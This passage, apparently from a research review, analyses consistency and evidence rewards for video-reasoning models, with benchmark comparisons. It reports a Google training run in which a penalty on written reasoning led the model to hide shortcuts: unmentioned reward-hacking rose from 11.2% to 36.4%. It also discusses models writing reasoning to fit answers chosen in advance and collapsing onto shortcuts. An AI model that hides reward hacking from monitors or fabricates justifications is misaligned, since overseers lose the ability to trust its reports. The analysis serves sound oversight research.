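| MVBench | 63.6 | 59.8 | 63.9 | 64.1 |
| Video-MMMU | 47.3 | 47.8 | 52.3 | 52.7 |
| VideoHallucer | 51.8 | 44.1 | 44.2 | 53.1 |
| EventHallusion | 64.5 | 67.3 | 51.4 | 70.0 |

Over all ten benchmarks, Video-VER beats direct answering by about 1.7 points on average, and on Video-MME by 0.1.

Comparing Video-VER with the untrained model doesn't isolate the effect of the evidence reward, because Video-VER was also fine-tuned on written traces and trained with ordinary GRPO rewards. Video-R1 is a better comparison, since Luo and colleagues reused much of its training data. The two models score almost the same on the general benchmarks, but Video-VER scores 8.9 and 18.6 points higher on the two benchmarks that test for invented details. This is the best evidence that the reward works as intended, although the models' training also differed in other ways.

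The exact form of the evidence mattered less. When Luo and colleagues replaced the question-specific details with general video captions, scores fell on nine of the ten benchmarks, but never by more than 0.8 points.

### A consistency reward combined with misleading text

Zhao and colleagues wanted a model that was consistent and resisted misleading text. In one of their training mixtures, they added a caption or the opening of a trace to 40% of the spatial and counting questions. The added text was right half the time, so the model couldn't succeed by always distrusting it. After this training, accuracy with misleading captions came close to accuracy on ordinary prompts. The model improved less when the false statement was in its own trace, and it continued to drift away from consistent reasoning.

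They then gave credit only when the answer was correct and the trace supported it. This preserved consistency, but when combined with the altered questions, it made training collapse onto a shortcut in which the model followed captions and trace openings that pointed to the right answer.

The new reward helps explain this, because it made recovering from false text harder while following true text stayed as easy as before. If the trace already begins "She picks up the milk carton", the model can continue in the same direction and give a correct, consistent response without checking the video. If it begins with the towel, the model must detect the error, correct it in writing and then answer B. Plain GRPO would reward answering B without the correction, but the new reward does not.

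Zhao and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can't produce both robustness and consistency unless the base model can already tell valid text from invalid text. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one family of models and one way of combining the rewards. Faithful GRPO improved both accuracy and consistency, but its training didn't include deliberately misleading text.

### Reasoning written to fit the answer

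A model can satisfy a consistency reward by letting its reasoning determine the answer, or by settling on an answer early and writing reasoning that leads to it. The reasoning matches the answer in both cases, so passing a consistency check doesn't show which one happened.

One of Cao and colleagues' own examples looks like reasoning written to fit the answer. The question is whether a traffic cone or a trailer is closer to the camera, and the correct answer is the cone. After plain GRPO, the model writes that the cone looks smaller than the trailer and is therefore farther away, then answers with the cone. After CORA, it again writes that the cone looks smaller and that the trailer is further back, but adds that the cone's "size and position suggest it is closer", and gives the same answer. Cao and colleagues present this as a corrected reasoning step, but the model has simply switched from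 treating the cone's apparent size as evidence that it is farther away to treating it as evidence that it is closer.

The last column of the CORA table also suggests that the method did not make the reasoning more reliable. If it had, traces that agree with their answers should have led to correct answers more often, but on three of the five benchmarks they did so slightly less often. The comparison is imperfect because CORA also makes some responses consistent that would otherwise not have been, and these may be on harder questions.

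However, the accuracy gains imply that some of the training changed how the models reach their answers, because rewording the explanation of a fixed answer wouldn't make more answers correct. The training may have done this by improving perception, which Chen and colleagues believe is the main effect of plain GRPO.

Editing the traces would test this directly. A tester could train two models on the same data, one with the consistency reward and one without, and insert the same false step into the traces of both. If the reward makes answers depend more on the reasoning, the model trained with it should more often follow the false step to a wrong answer or correct the step in writing. If the reward only teaches the model to write matching explanations, the false step should influence both models' answers about equally. The reference model in GRPO-CARE comes closest to this test because it measures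 how much a trace changes the probability of an answer. But it measures this in a copy of the model, and it counts a trace that names the answer as support.

The choice of judge affects how far to trust the published rates. Kancheti and colleagues used one model to score consistency during training and another, GPT-5.4, for the evaluation. CORA trained its classifier on GPT-5's labels and also used GPT-5 to judge the results, so the trained models may have learned patterns that GPT-5 in particular accepts.

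### A penalty on written reasoning at Google

Rewards for consistency act on what a model writes in its trace, and an incident at Google shows how such pressure can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or earning the reward without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small, did not test visual reasoning, and did not contribute to any production model.

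Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If those signs track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The penalty therefore did much more to hide shortcuts than to prevent them. In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

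A consistency reward doesn't punish a model for admitting something, so the result doesn't carry over directly. But it could remove a different warning sign, such as a contradiction between the trace and the answer. For example, a trace might support the milk carton while a planted star has shifted the answer to D. A model trained for consistency could avoid this contradiction by inventing a towel to justify D, and its trace would then look sound. None of these experiments shows this happening. Still, a high consistency rate is weaker evidence about a model's reasoning after developers have trained it to be consistent, so testers should give more weight to planted cues and edited traces, unless the training targeted those too.
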